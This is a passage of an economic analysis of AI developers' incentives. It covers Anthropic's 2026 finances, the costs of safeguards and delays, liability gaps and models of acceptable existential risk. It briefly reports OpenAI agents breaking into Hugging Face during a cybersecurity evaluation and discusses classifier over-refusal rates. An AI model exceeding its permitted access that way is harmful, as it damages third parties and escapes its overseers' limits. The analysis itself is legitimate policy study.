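The most favourable figure in the coverage of the filing was the 85% margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. This matches Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026, the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service. Kahn reports that this cost was $2.4 billion, about 15% of the $16.3 billion in revenue. The cost covers running models for customers, but not training new ones or paying researchers and sales staff.

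For every $100 that Anthropic took in during those six months, it spent about $15 on serving customers. Another $40 went on compute for training and research, and $49 on everything else, including staff. Its costs came to $104, so it made an operating loss of $4 despite the 85% margin. (Kahn gives a higher figure of $9.7 billion for research compute, but that is more than the company's whole compute bill and may include other research costs.)

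The 85% figure is more relevant to deciding how widely to deploy an existing model, because the training money is already spent. But if Anthropic has to buy the extra compute at high short-term prices, additional sales may earn less than the average.

The $40 spent on training and research is harder to classify. It doesn't rise with each sale, but if Anthropic stopped spending it, most of its revenue would be at risk within a year, since customers overwhelmingly use its newest models. Someone who counts only the $15 will therefore overestimate what the business earns in the long run. Comparing gross margins between developers also requires care, because a company that counts the cost of serving free users as marketing will report a higher margin than one that counts it as a cost of the service.

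### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they cover different contracts. Kahn used the October filing to count at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion including deals to lease chips. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts, Forlini (2026) reported planned spending of up to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz's total was roughly $800 billion.

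In its amended filings, Anthropic itself totaled its purchase commitments and leases. It put them at $895.4 billion on November 2, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, and raised the figure to $900.9 billion on November 10, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

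Anthropic may not end up paying all of it. 吕 reports that about $213.8 billion of the November 2 total depends on conditions, such as partners finding finance or regulators giving approval, or can be cancelled before the arrangement starts. That leaves about $682 billion. Some contracts can also be ended early. The investment firm InterCapital describes a deal with SpaceX worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can end with 90 days' notice.

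Other obligations are much firmer. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic owes Microsoft a minimum of $44.9 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Google $121.3 billion, whether or not it uses the cloud capacity. The payments come due only as the companies deliver that capacity.

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion in compute commitments due in the first 12 months. From then until the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year. If Anthropic kept earning $1.72 for each dollar of compute, its revenue would be about $200 billion a year, about three times the third-quarter pace. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, also concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. As of June, customers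 had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future service.

Amodei has said that Anthropic takes this risk because it has to arrange compute years before it knows how much demand there will be. If it orders too little, customers will go to competitors, and if it orders too much, its revenue may not cover the bill. He told a conference in December 2025 that the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, according to EconoTimes. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of payments at the first year's level.

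Before Anthropic signs one of these contracts, it can decide that a cautious release needs fewer chips, but once it has signed, using fewer chips saves it very little. If several developers have signed such contracts and demand turns out to be weak, they will all have spare chips and good reason to cut prices so that the chips get used. Customers would then keep more of the surplus, and the cloud companies would still collect their fees for as long as the developers could pay.

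Investors expect Anthropic to keep a large profit. Its share offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on the first day of trading. A company valued at 20 times its annual profit would have to earn $100 billion a year to be worth that much. The valuation reflects investors' hopes, and they had less evidence than usual because Anthropic had reported only one quarter with an operating profit.

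### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI has had more revenue than Anthropic did in its early years, and much larger losses. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reports that OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. These figures are less certain than Anthropic's, which come from a public filing. OpenAI's reported net loss was $60.4 billion, nearly three times its operating loss.

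In 2025, OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.10, so the two companies' finances were more similar that year than Anthropic's recent results suggest. Anthropic's costs fell to $1.04 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 because its revenue grew so quickly. A single year of heavy losses is therefore weak evidence that a developer can never make money.

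Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft. These payments were more than OpenAI's entire revenue, which shows how much of a developer's income can go to the company that supplies its compute. They don't show how much Microsoft kept as scarcity rent, because Microsoft had to pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of the same money.

吕 reports that in 2026 OpenAI reduced the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. 吕 links the cuts to a fall in technology shares, the rising cost of financing data centres and investors' doubts about how soon spending on compute would pay off. Even the lower valuation assumes large profits that OpenAI hasn't yet made.

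### From current models to an AGI-level system

Anthropic's accounts are good evidence that a developer can charge several times what a model costs to run while facing strong competitors. The simple price war between two equal developers hadn't happened by late 2026, but several things that prevented it might not last.

Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year equals about 0.17% of the $40 trillion that the company says knowledge workers generate. A company with such a small share can sell much more work without noticeably lowering the general price of skilled labour, so its accounts contain no evidence of how far that price would fall if AI did a large part of the world's knowledge work.

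Customers also notice differences between current models. One may write better code while another is stronger in science, and even the best fail at many tasks, so a small improvement can make an unusable result usable. If two developers both had AGI-level systems, many customers might not care which one they used. An accountant's office that needs its books done correctly gains little from a system that could also do original physics. For that sort of work, customers would choose the cheaper system, as in Bertrand's price war.

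In some work, however, being slightly better than a rival is worth a great deal. A trading firm with the second-best forecasts may lose money to the firm with the best, and a company in a billion-dollar lawsuit wants a better lawyer than its opponent's. The developer of the most capable system could keep charging high prices for such work even if ordinary office work had become almost free. It would then earn most of its profit from its newest system and a fairly small part of the market, so it could have more reason to release each new model quickly than to run as many copies as possible.

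## How much caution costs a profitable developer

The argument's fourth premise is that profit grows with the number of copies and that the developer loses profit by waiting. If so, a developer gives up profit when it adds safeguards to each use of a model, releases the model later, or limits who may use it. This lost profit is the cost of caution. For the same system, it can be tiny or enormous, depending mainly on whether the developer can get more compute and whether its customers can go elsewhere.

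### Safeguards on each use

Suppose a developer has enough compute for 100 hours of work. Each hour costs $3 to run and sells for $100, so the developer makes a profit of $9,700. If it then adds a safeguard that uses 20% of the compute, such as a second model that checks everything the first one writes, it has only 80 hours left to sell.

If the developer can rent more compute at the same price, it needs enough for 125 hours to sell 100, because 80% of 125 is 100. The extra compute costs $75, which lowers profit by 0.8%. If there is no more compute to rent, the developer sells 20 fewer hours and loses $2,000, or about 21% of its profit.

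At a price of $200 an hour, maintaining output would still cost $75, but losing 20 hours of sales would cost $4,000. High margins therefore make safeguards cheap when compute is plentiful and expensive when it is scarce. Most shortages fall between these cases, because developers can still rent chips at a higher price. If an hour's worth of compute cost $30, ten times the usual amount, the safeguard would cost $750. Above $80, the developer would lose less money by giving up the sales.

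The $2,000 loss also depends on the price staying at $100. If every developer had to add the same safeguard, there would be less work on sale and the price would rise. At $110 an hour, 80 hours would bring in $8,800, and the developer would lose $1,200.

Safeguards that require human labor can cost more than the compute. If an employee paid $100 an hour spends three minutes checking each hour of the system's work, checking 100 hours of work costs $500, compared with $300 for the compute.

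### What real safeguards have cost

Anthropic has measured the cost of Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that block attempts to get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2025 version raised compute costs by 23.7%. That increase is about 19% of the new total, close to the 20% in the example. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, though in a sample of 5,000 conversations this could have been chance. With the classifiers, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%.

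In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) concede that these costs made the system less practical to deploy. Their replacement works in two stages. As the model writes an answer, a simple program called a probe looks for signs of harmful content in numbers the model is already computing, which adds almost no compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1%. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

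Applied to the example of 100 hours of work, the two versions compare as follows.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Compute cost if more is available | $71 | $3 |
| Lost sales if no more compute is available | $1,916 | $99 |
| Lost sales from refusals | $38 | $5 |

The last row counts only the sale lost with each refusal, though an annoyed customer might leave altogether. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, so refusing their requests reduces revenue directly. The new design's main improvement was in compute, and it accounts for little of the fall in refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of the older design with different settings, it refused only 0.073% of requests.

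These costs are modest for a whole company. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Adding 23.7% to that would have cost about $570 million, or 3.5% of revenue, and adding 1% would have cost $24 million.

Safeguards that cover more subjects affect many more customers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, and attempts to train rival models on its answers. When a filter triggers, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8. If Anthropic earned half as much from the affected sessions, it would lose less than 2.5% of Fable 5's revenue.

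The cost falls very unevenly, however. In safety tests, Anthropic found that with the filters on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so a security firm would have little reason to pay for the newer model.

Anthropic also began storing all conversations with its most capable models for 30 days to investigate attacks. This takes little compute, but some businesses don't let suppliers keep their data. Mowshowitz lists the policy among the likely reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. If the policy cost Anthropic just 1% of that quarter's revenue, the loss was $170 million, seven times what the newer classifiers would have added to the compute bill over half a year. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which customers store the data on their own systems.

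All these measures are meant mainly to stop customers from misusing a model. Stopping an AGI-level system from acting against its developer's wishes might also require human approval of its decisions or limits on what it can do unsupervised. These safeguards could cost closer to the $500 of human checking than to the $3 of compute.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a developer's current model makes $1 billion a month after running costs, and its new one would make $1.5 billion. A six-month delay costs $3 billion rather than the full $9 billion the new model would make, because customers keep paying for the old one. But if a rival's better model takes 40% of the old model's business for those six months, the developer loses another $2.4 billion, and more if those customers don't come back.

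The developer may also get some of the $3 billion later, depending on how its rivals catch up. Suppose they learn by studying the new model and take a year from its release to match it. The developer still earns an extra $6 billion over that year, but a six-month delay means it receives the money six months later. At a discount rate of 9% a year, that costs it only about $250 million. If rivals are instead working independently and will catch up a year from now whatever the developer does, a six-month delay halves its time in the lead, and it loses the $3 billion permanently.

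Based on Anthropic's third-quarter sales, a six-month lead was worth an estimated $12 billion to $23 billion, or about $2 billion to $4 billion a month. A month's delay would cost that much only if it shortened the lead by a month.

Long compute contracts make waiting more expensive. Suppose the new model would bring in an extra $700 million a month and require $200 million a month in extra chip rental, which leaves the $500 million in the example. A developer that can postpone renting the chips loses $500 million for each month it waits. One that has already signed for them loses $700 million a month, or $4.2 billion in six months, unless it finds another use for them. Anthropic's commitments put it under this kind of pressure, though its large cash reserves make a delay easier to survive.

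A developer can sometimes avoid a delay by accepting cruder safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In the example, crude filters that reduce the new model's profit by 2.5% cost less than $40 million a month, while waiting for more precise ones costs $500 million. The developer would rather release the model with the crude filters, but this is a good decision only if those filters work.

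### Why high profits can also pay for caution

A developer with a very profitable system can afford expensive safeguards. If safeguards raised the running cost from $3 an hour to $12, a developer charging $100 an hour would still make $88. If competition had pushed the price down to $4, the developer would make only $1 an hour before adding safeguards, and a safeguard that took 20% of the compute would cut that to 25 cents.

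A developer in the lead also has a valuable business to protect, which is a reason to wait. Suppose a company expects to make the same profit every year indefinitely, and a delay only postpones those profits. At a discount rate of 9% a year, a one-month delay costs about 0.7% of their value. Waiting is worth it if the month's work lowers the chance of a disaster by more than 0.7 percentage points, where a disaster means one that would destroy the company. For a six-month delay, the threshold is about 4.2 points.

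These thresholds are the same whether the company expects to make $1 billion a year or $850 billion. A larger profit raises both the cost of waiting and the value of the business being protected, in the same proportion. So the size of the profit isn't by itself a reason to hurry, and it isn't enough to support the fourth premise.

The calculation favours haste when a delay loses profit permanently, for example because rivals will catch up on a fixed date. It also includes only harm to the company. A high margin makes safeguards affordable but doesn't give the developer a reason to buy them, because the developer making $97 an hour still keeps every dollar it doesn't spend on safety. The margin therefore helps most when managers already want to be careful or the law requires it.

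### Limited access and use inside the company

If the developer with 100 hours of work to sell accepted only vetted customers, and those customers wanted only ten hours, it would give up $9,000 in sales. It could recover some of that by charging them more or by using the spare capacity itself.

A developer would rather use its system than sell it when an hour of the system's work is worth more inside the company than a customer would pay. In trading, a forecast loses value once other traders have it. In research, the work may lead to a drug or a better model. A developer may also want to keep rivals from learning what its system can do or using it to catch up. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 deliberately gives worse answers to questions about building advanced AI, where good answers would help Anthropic's competitors.

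When compute is plentiful, the developer can both serve customers and use the AI internally, so any internal use worth more than $3 an hour is worthwhile. When compute is scarce, each hour used internally costs the developer the $100 that a customer would have paid. Suppose the developer has 100 hours available, and ten hours of internal research are worth $1,000 each, another 20 are worth $200 each, and another 30 are worth $90 each. The developer keeps the 30 hours that are worth more than $100 each and sells the other 70.

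A safeguard can change that division. If it takes 20% of the compute but covers only outside customers, an hour of compute that used to bring in $100 from them now brings in $80. Research worth $90 an hour becomes the better use. The developer now uses 60 hours' worth of compute itself and sells only 32 hours of work. The safeguard has moved much of the system's work to internal use, which it doesn't cover.

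Some internal uses already look valuable. Anthropic reports that its protein designers used Claude Mythos 5 (Fable 5 with some safeguards removed) to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and found strong candidates for nine of 14 targets. METR cites estimates by Anthropic's staff that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive, but advises great caution about such figures. Taken at face value, that increase would be worth an extra $450 an hour for a researcher paid $150 an hour.

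Keeping a system inside the company is a narrow deployment, but it has risks of its own. The copies may have access to the developer's code and computers, and fewer outsiders can notice problems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, because it was worried about damage to its own systems. It had never done this for a model before.

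Narrow deployment also concentrates power. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now had ways to break into almost every well-known piece of software. The article adds that this gave others much more reason to steal the model.

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a test of whether a developer will give up sales to be cautious. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. On April 7, the company announced it wouldn't make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that joined a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 others also received access.

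Anthropic said it held the model back because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Criminals could use the same ability to attack those systems. The company's safety policy didn't require it to hold the model back, so by this account the decision was voluntary.

Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, described sceptics who wondered whether Anthropic had limited the model's release because it lacked the compute to serve everyone. Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. But in leaked drafts quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos*, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make the model much more efficient before any general release.

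Prices fit that account. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $125 per million output tokens. When it released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks later, it charged $50. It planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks at first, then restore it when capacity allowed.

Both explanations may be true, since a shortage of compute makes this kind of caution cheap. Anthropic could use its chips to run older models instead of Mythos Preview, so it gave up only the difference in earnings. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, although it held the model back for most of that time, so the decision can't have driven many customers away. It also promised participants up to $100 million in free use, which was less than 1% of the quarter's revenue. The episode is good evidence that a developer will give up a modest amount of money for caution, but weak evidence that it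 would give up a large amount.

By late November, Anthropic was offering Fable 5.2 to everyone but Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. They were the same underlying model at the same price, and differed in their safeguards. Limited compute alone doesn't explain this later restriction, since it would have given Anthropic no reason to vet the customers of one and not the other.

Shortly before Fable 5's general release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that the company had not yet built strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) notes that the model came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares. Anthropic attributed the release to its new safeguards, which outside testers had spent many hours trying to break. A coming share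 sale would have made a new product more valuable, but the dates alone don't show that the sale affected the decision to release it.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the government had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company could comply only by disabling both for everyone. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reported their return on July 1. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, which limited the lost sales, but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from such events. Withdrawing a model that customers have started to rely on probably costs a developer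 more than releasing it three weeks later would have.

### Why the incentive survives without long-run profit

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion training a model, and competition leaves it with just enough income above its running costs to recover that money. The project makes no profit overall, but because the training money is already spent, the developer is $10 billion better off releasing the model than withholding it. If prices fell and it could recover only $6 billion, it would lose $4 billion by releasing the model and the full $10 billion by withholding it.

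If each hour of work costs $3 to run and sells for $3.50, the developer has to sell 20 billion hours to recover its $10 billion. That would take about 2.3 million copies working around the clock for a year, compared with about 12,000 if each hour sold for $100.

Customers would want the release even more than the developer would. If the work is worth $100 an hour to them, they gain $96.50 on each hour they buy at $3.50. They therefore have good reason to press for access and to object to safeguards that get in their way, as many users did when Fable 5 came out. The developer makes only 50 cents an hour, so it has little money to spend on caution. A safeguard that adds 75 cents to the cost of each hour would turn that profit into a loss of 25 cents, unless customers were willing to pay more for a safer system.

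## When the developer gains and others bear the harm

A developer with no rivals has little reason to hurry, because its customers can't go elsewhere while it makes a system safer. But it might still deploy a dangerous system if it would be paid while other people bore most of the harm. Economists call such harm an externality.

### Two rules for the same decision

A developer that cares only about its own money follows a private rule:

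deploy if profit > chance of disaster × the part of the loss the developer would bear

The social rule counts everyone's gains and losses:

deploy if total benefit > chance of disaster × total loss

Suppose a system would earn its developer $50 billion and bring total benefits of $500 billion, including the developer's gain. It has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The developer is worth $2 trillion, which is the most its owners can lose.

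| | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from deploying | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Loss in a disaster | $2 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 1% risk | $20 billion | $1 trillion |
| Expected result | $30 billion gain | $500 billion loss |
| Highest risk worth taking | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The developer deploys the system, although society would be better off without it. A safeguard that cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $500 billion to society, but the developer would pay at most $10 billion for it.

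The two rules differ because the developer gets 10% of the benefit and bears only 2% of the loss. If it kept 2% of the benefit, or $10 billion, it would refuse any risk above 0.5%, as society would. Nordhaus estimated that innovators in general keep a similar share, 2.2%, so a developer with a typical innovator's share would, by coincidence, make roughly the right decision.

A developer that keeps even less of the gain will be too cautious. If it earned $5 billion from the same system and the risk were 0.4%, its expected loss of $8 billion would exceed its earnings, and it would withhold the system. Society would gain $500 billion from the system and expect to lose $400 billion, so it would miss out on a net $100 billion.

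The same thing can happen with disasters that the developer can afford. If the worst outcome cost $1 trillion and the law made the developer pay all of it, a developer earning $50 billion would refuse any risk above 5%, even though the $500 billion benefit would justify a risk of up to 50%. The fifth premise, that the developer does not bear most of the possible harm, is therefore strongest for rare disasters that cost far more than the company is worth.

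### Why liability stops at the company's assets

If a court could make the developer pay the full $100 trillion, the developer would expect to lose $1 trillion and would not deploy. But a company can't pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take the risk in the first place. The developer in the example loses $2 trillion whether the disaster costs $5 trillion or $100 trillion, so it gains nothing by making the worst disasters less severe.

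The victims would probably receive much less than $2 trillion. Most of an AI company's market value comes from expected future profits, and a disaster could suddenly wipe out those expectations. Anthropic's $146.6 billion in available funds would cover about 0.15% of $100 trillion. The company's shareholders could still lose their whole investment, but they might lose most of it even if nobody sued. Damages therefore do most to deter accidents that the business would otherwise survive. They add no deterrent against human extinction, because no courts would remain to award them.

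Insurance could close part of this gap. An insurer that could pay $100 trillion would charge at least $1 trillion to cover a 1% risk of that loss, so the developer would give up a project that earned only $50 billion. If a safeguard halved the risk, the premium would fall by at least $500 billion, which would give the developer as much reason as society to want the safeguard.

However, an insurer can be judgment-proof too. An insurer with $100 billion in capital can't lose more than that, so it could sell the same policy for little more than $1 billion. Insurance can even reduce caution if the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one and charges both the same price.

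Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also wrote that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

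Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than a worst-case disaster would cause. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit, but it can pay these only as far as its assets allow.

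### Fines, lawsuits and proposed laws

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes, so a fine of that size barely affects the private rule. The reports may have more effect than the fine, because they could give customers and courts evidence they wouldn't otherwise have.

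In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI under existing law, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The attack happened before OpenAI had sold the agents' work to anyone, so a developer can harm outsiders even without wide deployment. If California wins, developers will have to allow for the cost of such harm when they decide how to test a model as well as when to release it.

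The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the December draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability could matter a great deal for accidents costing millions or billions of dollars, which a large developer can pay for, but it would add little for a $100 trillion disaster.

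The draft's other powers don't depend on how much a company owns. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also want civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Blocking a release works before anyone is hurt, but officials have to judge the risk correctly, and the developer usually knows more about its model than they do. Most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force.

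Other legislators want to make lawsuits easier. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would help third parties sue AI developers. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents with AI agents.

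### Why people might build a system they know is dangerous

The private rule describes a developer that cares only about money, but AI Impacts argues that people who care about humanity could make the same choice. Its example is someone who must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet built or try to call off the project. This person thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than a tenth of their career, and they would lose more than that by calling off the project.

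If calling it off would end their career, they would stop only if they valued humanity's future at least 100 times as much as their career. Someone who valued it less than that would not be unusually selfish. AI Impacts points out that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer strangers who would benefit more from it. The harm may also come decades after the decision, which gives the person time to enjoy the benefits. Many people also say they don't care about humanity's long-run survival for its own sake.

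The people running the developer would die too, which gives them a reason not to deploy the system. Suppose ten executives each own 1% of the $2 trillion developer. If they deploy the system, each gains $500 million from the profit and expects to lose $200 million from the 1% chance that the shares become worthless. Each therefore expects to gain $300 million in exchange for a 1% chance of death. Someone who already has $20 billion might well refuse, because another $300 million would hardly change their life. The risk of death is a weaker deterrent for an employee who would lose a career by refusing, or for a founder who wants fame or a place in history more than money.

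It also works only if the executives believe in the danger. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone are less likely to start or stay at an AI company, so the people deciding may be those who worry least. Making them pay for all the harm wouldn't correct a mistaken estimate. If they put the risk at 0.1% when it was 1%, they would expect the world to lose $100 billion and gain $500 billion, so they would deploy even under the social rule.

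A developer can also take the possibility of its own destruction seriously and still continue. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That estimate covers AI as a whole, so he can consistently believe that each of his company's own releases adds little risk, or that the company makes the overall outcome safer.

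A company can also give some control over deployment to people who don't profit from it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that generally elects a majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. This weakens the link between profit and the decision to deploy. However, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

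### How much risk would benefit everyone

The $100 trillion loss in the example was an assumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones avoids putting a dollar value on extinction by comparing years of life with years of consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services. He imagines that using AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year.

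Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of extinction therefore costs about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it is worth using AI for a while. As people get richer, however, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. The time to stop comes when:

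yearly risk × value of a year of life = yearly growth

With 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk from AI, society should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the loss is equivalent to 12% of consumption from the start, which is more than the 10% gained from growth, so society shouldn't use AI at all.

How soon a year of life becomes worth ten years of consumption depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. Jones describes this with a number called γ. If γ is 1, doubling a rich person's consumption adds as much to their well-being as doubling a poor person's. Society should then use AI for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being approaches a limit as consumption grows. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by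 57%, and accept a 4% chance of extinction.

In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. AI either raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite immediately, and it may also double life expectancy. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in each case.

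| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people already have close to the most well-being that wealth can provide. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because each extra year adds as much well-being as the year before.

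Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones gives future years much more weight, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if people live no longer than before. If lifespans double, it rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all later generations would live longer too.

Jones's formula also helps test the reply that developers would die too. When γ is 2, the risk a person should accept for unlimited wealth is inversely proportional to what they already spend. Someone who spends $4 million a year, 100 times the average, should accept a risk of only about 0.07%. But if they also expect AI to double their life expectancy, they should accept about 25%. A rich founder who wants only money should therefore be very cautious, while one who hopes to live much longer could rationally take a large risk. Other people might judge that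 risk differently but wouldn't make the decision.

Jones doesn't offer these figures as advice about whether to stop. The model leaves out the possibility that waiting would make AI safer. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many would disagree.

### What society would pay for safety

A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), takes it as given that someone will build advanced AI. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide which safety measures are worth their cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the economy's annual output of $85,000 per person. Across 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. The developer in the example would pay only $20 billion to avoid a 1% risk of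 losing its own value. Jones writes that AI laboratories' actions have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

Jones then estimates how much a country should spend on safety. In the central case, a 1% risk arrives after ten years, and spending a whole year's output on safety would remove a quarter of that risk. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of output every year for the ten years. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the optimal share averages 8.1%, although it is zero in a third of them.

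These percentages look far too high. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equations appear to include ten years of spending when calculating the safety gained, but only one year of the consumption given up to pay for it. With all ten years of lost consumption included, the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend in the central case would be zero.

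The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on this part of the model. Society has good reason to pay a lot for safety if the money achieves more than Jones assumes, and money spent on developers' own safety measures may achieve more. Anthropic's newer classifiers, for example, add only about 1% to the computing needed to run an AI model, though they address only misuse.

### The lives that delay would cost

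The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that deciding not to deploy AI also causes deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation avoids the risk of dying in surgery, but the disease will eventually kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that AI far more capable than people could cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

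The simplest version of the argument compares life expectancies. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live another 1,400 years or so. Launching AI with a chance x of killing everyone immediately raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

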